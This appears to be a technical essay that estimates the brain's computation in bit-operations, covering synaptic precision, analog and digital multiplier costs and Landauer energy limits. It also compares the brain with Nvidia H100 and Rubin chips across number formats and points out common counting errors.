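The first four descriptions differ by a factor of 64 if we count only multiplication, but by a factor of 7 if we also count addition. For a 1-bit spike, addition accounts for most of the bit-operations. A computer that acts only when a spike arrives doesn't need to multiply. ACEv2, Neseem and colleagues' measure of computation, likewise counts multiplication by a 1-bit number as zero.

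The 1 × 5 description fits the rat measurements best, but 5 bits are enough only if the format spaces its values like the spine sizes. Successive spine sizes differ by about 17%. An integer format has equal steps, so each step would have to be about 17% of the smallest size. Covering a 60-fold range would then take 60/0.17 ≈ 350 values, or 9 bits, and the event would take 9 BOP plus the addition. A floating-point format with three exponent bits, two fraction bits and no sign would need only 5 bits, and its steps of 14% to 25% are about as fine as those between spine sizes. Carlsmith's guess that 8 bits would be adequate is therefore less generous than it seems if the format is an integer one.

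One 4 × 4-bit multiplication replaces several synaptic events, because its first operand is a firing rate. Counting up to 15 spikes takes 15 seconds at one spike per second, or 0.15 seconds at 100 per second. Assigning 16 BOP to every spike would therefore count the same work repeatedly. Carlsmith makes a similar point about rate-based models, which he thinks need fewer than two FLOP per spike.

None of these descriptions includes the randomness of release. Aimone and Misra point out that although a synapse's effect is thought to have low precision, its probability of responding can take any value between 0 and 1. To imitate this, a computer could compare an 8-bit random number with an 8-bit release probability at each event. The comparison needs about as much circuitry as an 8-bit addition, but the computer also has to generate the random number. Carlsmith guesses that including the randomness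 would not require many extra operations, and notes that most neural network models leave it out. But Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist he consulted, considered it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complicated ways.

The number of operations per event could matter more than their bit width. Carlsmith cites a 2010 estimate by the electrical engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who allowed 40 FLOP to model how a synapse's response rises and fades over 20 milliseconds. If those were all 8-bit multiplications, they would take 2,560 BOP, about 500 times as many as multiplying a spike by a 5-bit strength. Two other experts thought a model could summarise this process with much less computation or leave it out.

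### What precision costs an analog device

Neurons combine signals directly through the physics of the synapse and the cell membrane, as in an analog circuit, rather than multiplying by adding up rows of partial products.

According to Sarpeshkar's *Analog Versus Digital* (1998), multiplying two currents to 8-bit precision takes 4 to 8 transistors in an analog circuit and about 3,000 in a digital one. The analog circuit needs so few transistors because, at low voltages, a transistor's current grows exponentially with its voltage. Adding two voltages therefore multiplies the corresponding currents, just as adding logarithms multiplies numbers. Adding two currents only requires joining their wires.

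The disadvantage of analog computation is that noise makes extra precision very hard to achieve. Gaining one bit means halving the noise relative to the signal. One way is to average the outputs of several copies of the circuit, but averaging k copies reduces independent noise only by a factor of √k, so each extra bit takes four times as many copies. The analog circuitry needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of bits, while the size of a digital multiplier grows with the square of that number.

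The precision at which digital needs fewer transistors than analog depends on how precise the basic analog circuit is. The table assumes that an 8-transistor multiplier gives either 4 or 8 bits, and that designers add copies for more precision. The digital column uses the transistor formula for long multiplication, which gives a lower count at 8 bits than Sarpeshkar's.

| Precision | Digital transistors | Analog, if one circuit gives 4 bits | Analog, if one circuit gives 8 bits |
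|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 368 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 bits | 960 | 128 | 8 |
| 8 bits | 1,824 | 2,048 | 8 |
| 10 bits | 2,960 | 32,768 | 128 |
| 12 bits | 4,368 | 524,288 | 2,048 |
| 14 bits | 6,048 | 8.4 million | 32,768 |

The crossover is just under 8 bits in the first case and between 12 and 13 bits in the second. At the precision of a synapse, analog multiplication needs far fewer transistors in both cases, but its energy use is disputed.

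Sarpeshkar argues that the most efficient design mixes analog and digital, spreading the information over many wires with an optimal signal-to-noise ratio on each. For example, suppose that carrying b bits on one wire takes 4^b units of resources to keep the noise low enough, plus a fixed 100 units for the wire itself. Sending 8 bits then takes 65,636 units on one wire, 712 on two wires with 4 bits each, 464 on four wires with 2 bits each, and 832 on eight wires with 1 bit each. The best choice here is 2 bits per wire, but it would be more if the fixed amount per wire were much higher.

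He thinks the brain probably computes in this mixed way, and that this helps explain how it runs on about 12 watts. Neurons add up graded signals but communicate by spikes, and they spread information over a very large number of connections. If he is right, the low precision of individual synapses may be an efficient use of resources rather than a defect.

### Are bits a fair description of a synapse?

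The main argument for describing synapses in bits is that noise limits how many different values any analog signal can convey. A digital part with somewhat finer steps than the noise could replace an analog part with little effect on the rest of the system. Artificial neural networks can still perform learned computations after a great deal of rounding, although some parts of them tolerate it better than others. Any estimate of how much digital hardware would be enough to do the brain's work, such as Carlsmith's, has to assume some bit width.

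One objection is that a synapse, unlike a digital multiplier, has no fixed width. It transmits a fraction of a bit in one event and more than 2 bits over a hundred spikes, and its long-term size stores perhaps 4 or 5 bits. Some biological signals also change continuously, so the number of bits they convey per second depends on how quickly they can change and how noisy they are. A simulation might have to update such a signal many times during one event, even if each update needs only a few bits.

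Bit-operations also reflect the resources that digital circuits need, which differ from those a synapse needs. Going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies the BOP for a multiplication by 4. If a synapse had to average out its noise like the analog circuits in the table, the same improvement would take 256 times the resources. The number of BOP needed to replace a synapse is therefore a poor measure of the resources the synapse itself uses.

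## What energy limits follow when the brain's operations are counted in bits?

The brain uses at most about 20 watts, and erasing one bit of information requires a minimum energy set by physics, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Converting this to a limit on operations requires assuming how many bits each operation erases, which depends on operand width. For ordinary digital multiplication, the limit is about 5 × 10^19 operations per second at 4 bits and 9 × 10^17 at 32 bits. The brain may not compute in this way, so it is less clear whether such a limit applies to it.

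### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer can't erase information without releasing heat. A bit of unknown value has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. But the laws of physics never merge two different pasts into the same present, so the difference must survive somewhere, in the motion of the surrounding atoms. The entropy of the surroundings, which measures how many states they could be in, has to rise by at least as much as the entropy of the bit falls. At a temperature T, this takes:

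energy per erased bit ≥ k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin.

The same rule covers any step that discards information about its inputs. Hänninen, Lent and Snider (2014) calculate this loss for an AND gate in *Quantifying Irreversible Information Loss in Digital Circuits*. Two random inputs carry 2 bits of information. The output is 0 three quarters of the time, so it carries only 0.811 bits, and the gate loses the other 1.189 bits on average.

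At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. Carlsmith divides the brain's power use, which he takes to be 20 watts, by this figure to get a maximum of 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. He chose 20 watts as a high estimate. Most published figures lie between 10 and 20 watts, and perhaps 40% of the energy goes to upkeep rather than signalling. Cold air outside the head would not raise the maximum, because the brain releases its heat into the blood and skull.

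### From erasures to operations

An operation that takes two n-bit numbers and produces one n-bit number loses about n bits, unless the computer keeps a copy of the inputs. On this assumption, Carlsmith's budget allows about 2 × 10^21 operations per second at 4 bits, or 9 × 10^20 at 8 bits.

Real circuits also lose information at intermediate steps. Carlsmith cites a 2011 paper by Ismo Hänninen and two co-authors that compared designs for digital multipliers. The most efficient design erased 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 128 bits when n is 4 and 512 when n is 8. The table applies both assumptions to the brain's budget and extends Carlsmith's figures to 16 and 32 bits.

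| Operand width | Operations per second, n erasures each | Multiplications per second, 8n² erasures each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 2 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 |
| 8 bits | 9 × 10^20 | 1 × 10^19 |
| 16 bits | 4 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^18 |
| 32 bits | 2 × 10^20 | 9 × 10^17 |

Going from 4 bits to 32 lowers the limit 8-fold in the first column and 64-fold in the second, the same factors that linear and quadratic weighting give. Multiplying two n-bit numbers takes n² bit-operations (BOP) and erases 8n² bits, so each BOP erases 8 bits. In the second column, the brain could therefore perform about 9 × 10^20 BOP per second at any width.

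In *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier*, Hänninen, Lu and colleagues (2013) analysed a 4-bit multiplier they had designed and fabricated. It has about 140 gates that lose information, and they estimate that each loses up to two bits, for a total of 280 erasures. That is about twice what the 8n² formula gives.

Multiplication itself requires far fewer erasures. In theory, a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers and keeps the full 8-bit product needs to erase only 5 bits. More input pairs give zero than any other product, 31 of the 256 possible pairs, and 5 extra bits are enough to record which pair it was. This minimum grows linearly with the number of bits in each input. Carlsmith's first assumption is therefore close to the theoretical minimum for multiplication, and his second is closer to what ordinary circuits erase.

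Existing chips erase even more bits, about one each time a transistor switches. Carlsmith cites 32-bit multipliers with more than 20,000 transistors. If every transistor switched once per multiplication, the limit would fall to about 3 × 10^17 32-bit multiplications per second.

All of these limits are above 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range for the brain, so they constrain only higher estimates. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the output of a detailed model of a single neuron. One such network takes about 10^10 FLOP/s, which would come to 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. Doing this with 8-bit digital multiplications would erase 5 × 10^23 bits per second and take at least 1,500 watts. The brain can't be working that way, though a computer that imitated it by this method might need all those operations.

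### A limit for conventional chips

Landauer's limit leaves out most of what makes real chips use energy. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could become if engineers kept improving them. They counted the energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²

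Capacitance measures how much charge a wire takes up at a given voltage. These are their ranges for a chip at its limit:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Transistor switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules |
| Wires charged per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 farads |
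| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The energy per switch is 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, because a transistor has to hold its state reliably against thermal noise. The lowest estimate of the number of switches assumes a bare 4-bit multiplier of about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch in each operation. The highest assumes that every transistor switches and that there are ten times as many, to allow for control circuits. A tenfold overhead is realistic. Nvidia's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve FP16, that is about ten times the 4,800 that Ho and colleagues estimate for a 16-bit multiplier.

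Drawing random values from these ranges gave a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, with one standard deviation being a factor of about five in either direction. To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues converted it to FP16 by dividing by 16, assuming that energy per operation grows with the square of the bit width. The result, 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule, is about 200 times the H100's efficiency.

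The limit assumes 4-bit operations, partly because narrow operations use the least energy and neural networks tolerate them, and partly because 4 bits is consistent with estimates of the brain's precision. A chip at this limit, running on the brain's 20 watts, would perform about 10^17 FP4 operations per second. By the same square rule, it would perform about 2 × 10^16 per second at 8 bits and 1.5 × 10^15 at 32 bits.

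The 4-bit figure is nearly 600 times lower than the limit in the earlier table for 4-bit digital multiplication. It is somewhat optimistic, because the wire lengths cover only the arithmetic unit, not the much longer path to main memory. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues based their transistor count on 4-bit integers, while FP4 significands have only 2 bits.

This result applies to digital chips that represent information by electric charge, keep memory separate from processing and turn nearly all the energy of each switch into heat. It doesn't directly limit the brain, which stores information at the synapses that use it and does much of its signalling in analog form.

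### Can erasures limit what the brain computes?

Carlsmith calls bounding the brain's FLOP/s by the number of bits it erases the "limit method". He thinks Landauer's principle alone can't set this bound, because the brain may not perform anything like a FLOP. He compares the problem to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs from the amount of mortar in an old one. The mortar gives an upper limit if the old bridge is brick and each brick takes a pound of mortar, but a steel bridge may contain hardly any mortar and still do work that would take a great many bricks.

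The number of erasures also doesn't measure how difficult a computation is. Factoring 91 into 7 × 13 loses no information, because multiplying the factors gives 91 again. Factoring a product of two primes with hundreds of digits loses no information either, but it could take an enormous number of operations.

A computer can in principle avoid nearly all erasures by using reversible steps, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. For example, it can replace 5 and 9 with 5 and 14, since subtracting 5 from 14 gives back the 9. After a long computation, it can copy the answer and then run the steps backward, which undoes the intermediate results without erasing them.

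Hänninen and Lu's team simulated their 4-bit multiplier working this way. They supplied power that rose and fell gradually in 11 stages, instead of a constant voltage, so that the circuit computed the product and then undid the computation. At speeds up to a million cycles per second, the reversible mode used nearly 100 times less power than the ordinary one. The advantage disappeared at a few tens of millions of cycles per second, because faster voltage changes waste more energy.

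### What the experts said

Carlsmith consulted several experts about the method. Most thought, for different reasons, that replicating the brain was very unlikely to take more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases.

David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, considered the calculation a legitimate rough first estimate of the brain's maximum erasures, but thought a rigorous version would be a large research project (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*, 2020). Landauer's original formula assumes two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature, but the brain has several sources and sinks of heat, its bits are correlated, and new information keeps arriving through the senses.

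Wolpert also doubted that reversible computing saves energy in a machine that people want to reuse, since the machine must eventually erase its stored information and old inputs. The physicist Jess Riedel disagreed. He said that in most interesting computations, the intermediate results take up far more memory than the inputs and outputs, so clearing them reversibly avoids most of the erasures. He estimated that this would make the computation two or three times slower (Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020)).

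Riedel still expected the brain to erase a lot of information. Trillions of photons may reach the eye from an approaching rock, but the brain only needs to decide whether to dodge left or right, and it discards most of the rest. Human-written software also uses many irreversible steps. He thought one FLOP per erasure would be enough, provided a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead, and he would find it fairly shocking if that were false.

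The physicist Jared Kaplan expected roughly one erasure per operation in any computing system. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), he called the bound reasonable but very loose, and compared it to using the world's population to limit the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. He thought the brain was far from reversible because it relies on diffusion, which always increases entropy, and wastes energy by making signals large enough to stand out from noise.

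Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, rejected any bound based on erasures alone. Reversible operations can be just as useful as irreversible ones, and brains might have relied on them from the start if evolution had found parts that could perform them. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), he argued instead from the brain's hardware. Cells get most of their energy from ATP molecules, and he was very willing to bet that the brain uses at least 10 of them for each FLOP's worth of useful computing.

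Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, so at 10 molecules per FLOP, 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough. Each molecule releases about 25 kT of energy, so 10 of them could power about 360 erasures. By the 8n² formula, a 4-bit multiplication needs 128 erasures and an 8-bit one needs 512. Christiano's limit therefore falls between the limits for 4-bit and 8-bit digital multiplication, although he didn't count bits to reach it.

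Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, was the most cautious. He thought some nearly reversible processes, such as chemical reactions close to equilibrium, might contribute to the brain's computation, and that neuroscientists know too little to rule this out. But he expected their effect to be small, and he saw no sign in biology of the precision engineering that reversible computers need (Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020)).

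The known energy use of neurons supports the hardware argument. A spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 kT, although it is often treated as a single yes-or-no signal. Biology can be much more efficient. Wolpert notes that the cell's machinery for making proteins comes within about a factor of 100 of Landauer's limit, though he expected neurons to do much worse.

Carlsmith concludes that the brain's abilities are very unlikely to require more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and that even 10^20 is probably more than enough. He bases this mostly on the hardware arguments and the experts' confidence. He points out that an argument based on hardware gives no special reason to allow exactly one FLOP per Landauer erasure.

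Frank and Riedel both suggested counting simple logic operations instead of FLOP, and Riedel noted that logic operations are more directly connected to erasures. Bit-operations are closer to logic operations than FLOP are, but they still describe a digital circuit.

### The dispute over analog multiplication

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has claimed that the brain uses about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, argues that the brain's energy use is close to the limit for conventional computers.

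Cannell treats a synapse as an analog multiplier with about 8 bits of precision. Its signal consists of charge carriers, such as ions or electrons, whose number varies randomly. As with averaged copies of an analog circuit, each extra bit of precision takes four times as many carriers, so b bits take about 4^b. At 8 bits this is 65,536, or roughly 100,000. He estimates the minimum energy at about 10^−15 joules, or 6,000 electronvolts (eV).

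Yudkowsky found this implausible. A synapse passes on a spike by releasing thousands of transmitter molecules, thousands of ions then flow through the receiving cell's membrane, and the cells have to pump all of them back. Cannell replied that besides sending a one-bit signal, a synapse stores a connection strength, multiplies the signal by it and adjusts it during learning. He thinks storing the strength takes about 8 bits, even if the signals need only 4 or fewer.

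*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell on the same forum, points out that physics doesn't require multiplication to be analog. A digital computer that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then erases both has to erase at most 16 bits. That takes 0.32 eV at about 0.02 eV per bit, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. The reply also argues that sending information along a wire requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

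Part of the disagreement is about reliability. If an energy barrier E keeps a bit in place, thermal noise overcomes it with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). A barrier of kT ln 2 would fail half the time, so Cannell allows about 1 eV per bit, about 50 times more. The reply accepts that a reliable bit needs a high barrier, but argues that a well-designed device could recover most of this energy when it erases the bit. Frank, who joined the discussion, was less interested in the best way to erase bits than in reversible computing, which can in theory use less energy by avoiding most erasures.

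Cannell answered that he meant only conventional, irreversible computers, in which the energy of each bit and each wire turns into heat. He agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. With that restriction, his figure is plausible for 8-bit multiplication. Converting Ho and colleagues' estimate from 4 bits to 8 by the square rule gives 8.5 × 10^−16 joules per operation, close to Cannell's 10^−15. But Ho and colleagues estimated what engineers could achieve with one kind of chip, and their figure is far above the thermodynamic minimum.

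The choice of 8 bits also matters a great deal. By Cannell's rule, an analog signal with 5 bits of precision needs only 1,024 carriers, 64 times fewer than one with 8 bits. Synapse sizes in the rat hippocampus have about 5 bits of precision. A single synaptic event is even less precise, because synapses often fail to release any transmitter. Putting thousands of molecules in each packet doesn't remove that noise, though the synapse may need them to produce a large enough response.

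The table shows how far the brain would be from Landauer's limit if each synaptic event were equivalent to a digital multiplication, at 8 erasures per BOP. At that limit, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for 700 million erasures per event if there were 10^13 events per second, or 7 million if there were 10^15.

| Work attributed to one event | BOP | Erasures | Brain's energy use relative to the limit |
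|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit spike × 5-bit strength | 5 | 40 | 200,000 to 20 million times |
| 8 × 8 bits | 64 | 512 | 10,000 to 1 million times |
| 32 × 32 bits | 1,024 | 8,192 | 900 to 90,000 times |

The first row is especially rough because multiplying by a single bit needs none of the adders that cause many of the erasures in a wider multiplier. The brain looks more efficient when more bits are attributed to each event. Yudkowsky's factor of a million fits within the first two rows, but even at 32 bits the brain would use hundreds of times more energy than the erasures require.

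## How does weighting by width change the comparison between brains and chips?

If every operation counts as one, the brain's synaptic events match about three of Nvidia's H100 chips running in FP32, or a tenth of one running in FP8. If each event counts as a 1-bit spike times a 5-bit strength, and both sides are measured in bit-operations (BOP), the brain matches less than 2% of an H100 in either format. One H100 still couldn't run 50 brains, because it can't split its wide multipliers into enough narrow ones. The two counts measure different things, and published comparisons often leave out the width.

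### The numbers on each side

Carlsmith estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events occur in the brain each second. This comparison uses 10^14 and counts one MAC per event, leaving out learning and the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Using 10^13 or 10^15 instead would make every figure ten times smaller or larger, respectively.

For the H100, NVIDIA lists 67 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, 1,979 trillion in BF16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8. The last two figures assume sparsity, so they include multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Without sparsity, the speeds are half as high (NVIDIA, 2024), or 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. These lower speeds are the right ones to compare with the brain, because the brain's count includes only synapses that a spike reaches.

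A MAC counts as two FLOP, so the H100 performs 33.5 trillion MACs per second in FP32, 495 trillion in BF16 and 990 trillion in FP8. The brain's size in chips is then:

chips = (events per second × weight of an event) / (MACs per second × weight of a MAC)

An unweighted count gives each operation a weight of 1, a linear count weights it by operand width, and a quadratic count weights it by the product of the two operand widths. Under quadratic weighting, for example, a brain with 1 × 5-bit events comes to (10^14 × 5) / (9.9 × 10^14 × 64) = 0.0079 chips running in FP8. Where an event has two different widths, the linear rows below use the larger one, as the US export formula does.

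| Count | Synaptic event | H100s in FP32 | H100s in BF16 | H100s in FP8 (E4M3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | One MAC | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Linear | 5-bit | 0.47 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Linear | 8-bit | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic, chip's storage width | 1 × 5 | 0.015 | 0.0039 | 0.0079 |
| | 4 × 4 | 0.047 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| | 8 × 8 | 0.19 | 0.051 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic, chip's significand width | 1 × 5 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
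| | 4 × 4 | 0.083 | 0.051 | 0.10 |
| | 8 × 8 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

### Why the figures move

Weighting by width narrows the gaps between formats. The H100 is 30 times as fast in FP8 as in FP32, but under quadratic weighting by storage width, each FP8 multiplication counts for one-sixteenth as many BOP, so the chip's BOP per second only roughly doubles. The largest figure in a row is 30 times the smallest in the unweighted count, 7 times in the linear counts, about 4 times when weighted quadratically by storage width, and twice when weighted quadratically by significand width.

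The close agreement in the last three rows is partly luck. FP32 runs on different circuits from the other two formats, which use matrix multiplication units called Tensor Cores, and designers don't have to give both kinds of circuit the same number of partial products per second. FP16 doesn't agree as closely, because it runs at the same speed as BF16 but has an 11-bit significand instead of an 8-bit one. In FP16 the 1 × 5-bit brain comes to 0.0084 chips, about a quarter of the FP8 figure.

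Weighting also makes the brain look smaller relative to the chip whenever the brain's operands are narrower. If the chip uses FP8 and operations are weighted by storage width, a 1 × 5-bit event in the brain counts for 5 BOP and the chip's MAC for 64, so the brain shrinks by a factor of 13. In FP32, the MAC counts for 1,024 and the factor is 205. If both use 8-bit operands, the weights cancel and the ratio is 0.10 under all three counts.

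Once the chip's format is fixed, the comparison depends on the width assumed for the synapse. Describing a synaptic event as 4 × 4 bits instead of 1 × 5 multiplies the brain's quadratic figure by 3.2, and describing it as 8 × 8 multiplies the figure by 12.8. The evidence on synaptic precision doesn't settle which description is right.

The width assumed for the brain's events matters less when additions are counted as well. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, the full bit-operation formula gives 21 BOP for a 1 × 5-bit event and 90 for an 8-bit MAC. The brain is then equivalent to 0.024 H100s in FP8, three times the figure for multiplications alone. Assuming 8 × 8-bit events instead raises this only about fourfold.

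The significand rows count only part of each of the chip's numbers but all 5 bits of the synapse's strength. If that strength is a floating-point number with three exponent bits and two fraction bits, its significand has only 3 bits. The event then counts as 1 × 3 BOP rather than 1 × 5, and the brain's figures fall by 40%.

### The same comparison with a 2026 chip

Nvidia's Rubin chips are now on sale in large numbers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that systems containing them brought in $20 billion of revenue in a single quarter. The table uses Nvidia's figures for the speed of one Rubin chip without sparsity, which range from 130 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 to 35,000 trillion in NVFP4.

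| Count | Synaptic event | Rubins in FP32 | Rubins in BF16 | Rubins in FP8 | Rubins in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | One MAC | 1.5 | 0.050 | 0.011 | 0.0057 |
| Linear | 5-bit | 0.24 | 0.016 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| Quadratic, storage width | 1 × 5 | 0.0075 | 0.00098 | 0.00089 | 0.0018 |
| | 4 × 4 | 0.024 | 0.0031 | 0.0029 | 0.0057 |
| | 8 × 8 | 0.096 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Quadratic, significand width | 1 × 5 | 0.013 | 0.0039 | 0.0036 | 0.0071 |

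In the unweighted count, the brain's computation relative to a chip's is 270 times as large when the chip runs in FP32 as when it runs in FP4. Quadratic weighting by storage width reduces this spread to a factor of 8, and weighting by significand width reduces it to a factor of 4.

Weighting by width also makes chips seem to be gaining on the brain more slowly. Moving from an H100 in FP8 to a Rubin in FP4 gives 18 times as many MACs per second but only 4.4 times as many BOP. The larger figure is the relevant one if 4-bit operations are good enough for the job.

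### Matching the count to the question

To tell whether a chip has enough arithmetic to run the brain's operations, the relevant comparison is between the unweighted count and the chip's peak speed in the narrowest format that is precise enough. For a synapse with about 26 strengths over a 60-fold range, FP4 is too coarse, since its largest value is only 12 times its smallest non-zero one. One of the two standard FP6 formats would do. It has three exponent bits, two fraction bits and a sign bit, which can distinguish synapses that excite a neuron from those that inhibit it. Rubin runs FP6 at the same speed as FP8, so the brain's operations would take 0.011 Rubins. The H100 has no listed FP6 speed, but at its FP8 speed they would take 0.10 H100s.

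The number format matters as well as the width. At the speeds that Tom's Hardware lists, a brain model that needed 8-bit integers would take 0.8 Rubins, 70 times as many as a model that could use 8-bit floating point (FP8).

Quadratic weighting suits questions about circuitry, such as how much multiplying hardware a purpose-built brain chip would need. At 1 × 5 bits each, the brain's events take 5 × 10^14 BOP per second, about 3% of what the H100's significand multipliers do in FP8. This comparison leaves out adders, wiring and memory.

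Linear weighting is the natural choice for data, and the number of chips needed becomes much larger. If a simulation reads a 5-bit synaptic strength from memory for each event, 10^14 events per second require reading 62.5 terabytes per second. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its main memory and a Rubin 19.2, so matching this rate would take 19 H100s or 3.3 Rubins. Storing 5 bits for each of 10^14 synapses takes 62.5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 780 H100s or 220 Rubins.

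| What the brain needs, at 1 × 5 bits | H100s | Rubins |
|---|---|---|
| Enough MACs per second (unweighted, FP8 or FP6 speed) | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| Multiplying circuitry at work (quadratic, FP8 significands) | 0.032 | 0.0036 |
| Reading a strength for each event (linear) | 19 | 3.3 |
| Storing 10^14 strengths (linear) | 780 | 220 |

The gap between arithmetic and data is wide because chips reach their peak speeds by reusing numbers. In FP8, an H100 performs about 295 MACs for every byte it can read from main memory, while a synaptic event uses the synapse's stored strength once. Spreading the brain over 780 H100s would provide enough bandwidth to read the strengths, but almost all of the multipliers would be idle.

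The MAC count also omits the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith's least compute-intensive model puts this at 10^13 FLOP/s in total. In FP32, this computation takes 0.15 H100s, more than the 0.10 that all the synaptic MACs take in FP8. On Rubin the difference is larger, 0.077 chips compared with 0.011.

### Four ways to get the comparison wrong

An H100 performs 6.3 × 10^16 BOP per second in FP8, and the brain has 10^14 synaptic events per second. To compare them consistently, we must weight both by width or neither. One H100 equals 10 brains if neither is weighted, and 127 brains if both are measured in BOP and a synaptic event counts as 1 × 5 bits. Dividing the chip's BOP by the brain's unweighted events gives 630 brains, but this weights only the chip.

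The opposite mistake is easy to make with Robert Freitas's 1996 estimate of about 10^12 FLOP/s. Because he divided by a 64-bit word, the estimate already includes a linear weighting and should be compared with a chip's 64-bit speed. The H100 reaches 67 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits on its Tensor Cores, so the brain equals 0.015 H100s. Comparing the same estimate with the H100's FP8 speed gives 0.0005, which is 30 times less. Rubin has only 33 trillion FLOP/s of native FP64, so by Freitas's measure the brain equals twice as many Rubins as H100s.

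Another error is to count narrow operations that a wide multiplier can't perform. An FP32 multiplier uses a full operation to multiply a 1-bit spike by a 5-bit strength, so running the brain's events in FP32 takes three H100s, the same as in the unweighted count. Weighting by width lowers the FP32 figure for the 1 × 5-bit brain to 0.015 H100s, which wrongly implies that one chip could run nearly 70 brains.

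The last error is confusing FLOP with MACs. Carlsmith's minimum of one FLOP per synaptic event covers "one addition and/or multiply operation", but in chip specifications an addition and a multiplication count as two FLOP. Dividing 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain by the H100's 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 gives 0.05 chips, which is half the correct figure if each event occupies a MAC. Even an event that needs only an addition occupies a full MAC in a matrix unit, because the unused multiplication can't be used for anything else.

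One estimate posted online combines this error with a sparse speed. It assumes 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, updated 1,000 times per second with 8-bit MACs, which makes 6.8 × 10^16 MACs per second. It counts these as 68,000 trillion operations and divides by the H100's advertised speed of about 4,000 trillion operations per second to get 17 H100s. That speed counts each MAC as two operations and is doubled again by sparsity, so the true requirement is four times as high, about 69 H100s.

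That estimate does state its width. Its time step affects the result far more than the arithmetic slip does, because it assumes that every synapse is updated each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives. If spikes arrived once per second and only spikes were counted, the requirement would fall a thousandfold, to 0.07 H100s. Carlsmith notes that counting by millisecond steps would raise his own starting point to between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s.

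### The widths in published comparisons

Carlsmith names no format for the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s, but it must be the one used by the chip's Tensor Cores. Depending on the version, NVIDIA's data sheet (2019) lists 112 to 130 trillion FLOP/s on the Tensor Cores and only 14 to 16.4 trillion in single precision (FP32). Carlsmith elsewhere gives the chip's power as 300 watts, which fits the version with a Tensor Core speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s.

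AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* explains that these cores multiply FP16 matrices and add the results in FP16 or FP32. Each core performs 64 fused multiply-adds per clock cycle, which count as 128 FLOP. Carlsmith's chip figure is therefore for 16-bit operations, while his guess for the synapse is 8 bits.

His best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain comes to 8 V100s at the Tensor Core speed or 64 at the FP32 speed. Quadratic weighting, with 8 bits for the brain and 16 for the chip, would reduce the 8 to 2. But 16-bit multipliers don't run any faster on 8-bit numbers, so the job would still take 8 V100s.

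Carlsmith also lists the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is close to its 2020 score on the standard supercomputer benchmark, which uses 64-bit arithmetic. Going by his figure for the V100, Fugaku equals 4,000 V100s. At the V100's 64-bit speed of 7.8 trillion FLOP/s, it equals about 51,000. Carlsmith puts both machines on the same scale as the brain, although his Fugaku figure counts operations four times as wide as those in his V100 figure.

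Carlsmith suggests a test for definitions of the brain's computing capacity. A good definition, when applied to a V100, should give the number of FLOP/s that the chip actually performs, which he puts at 10^14. But a V100 has at least three FLOP/s figures, from 7.8 to 125 trillion, depending on the numerical format, so a definition could pass the test only if it also specified a format.

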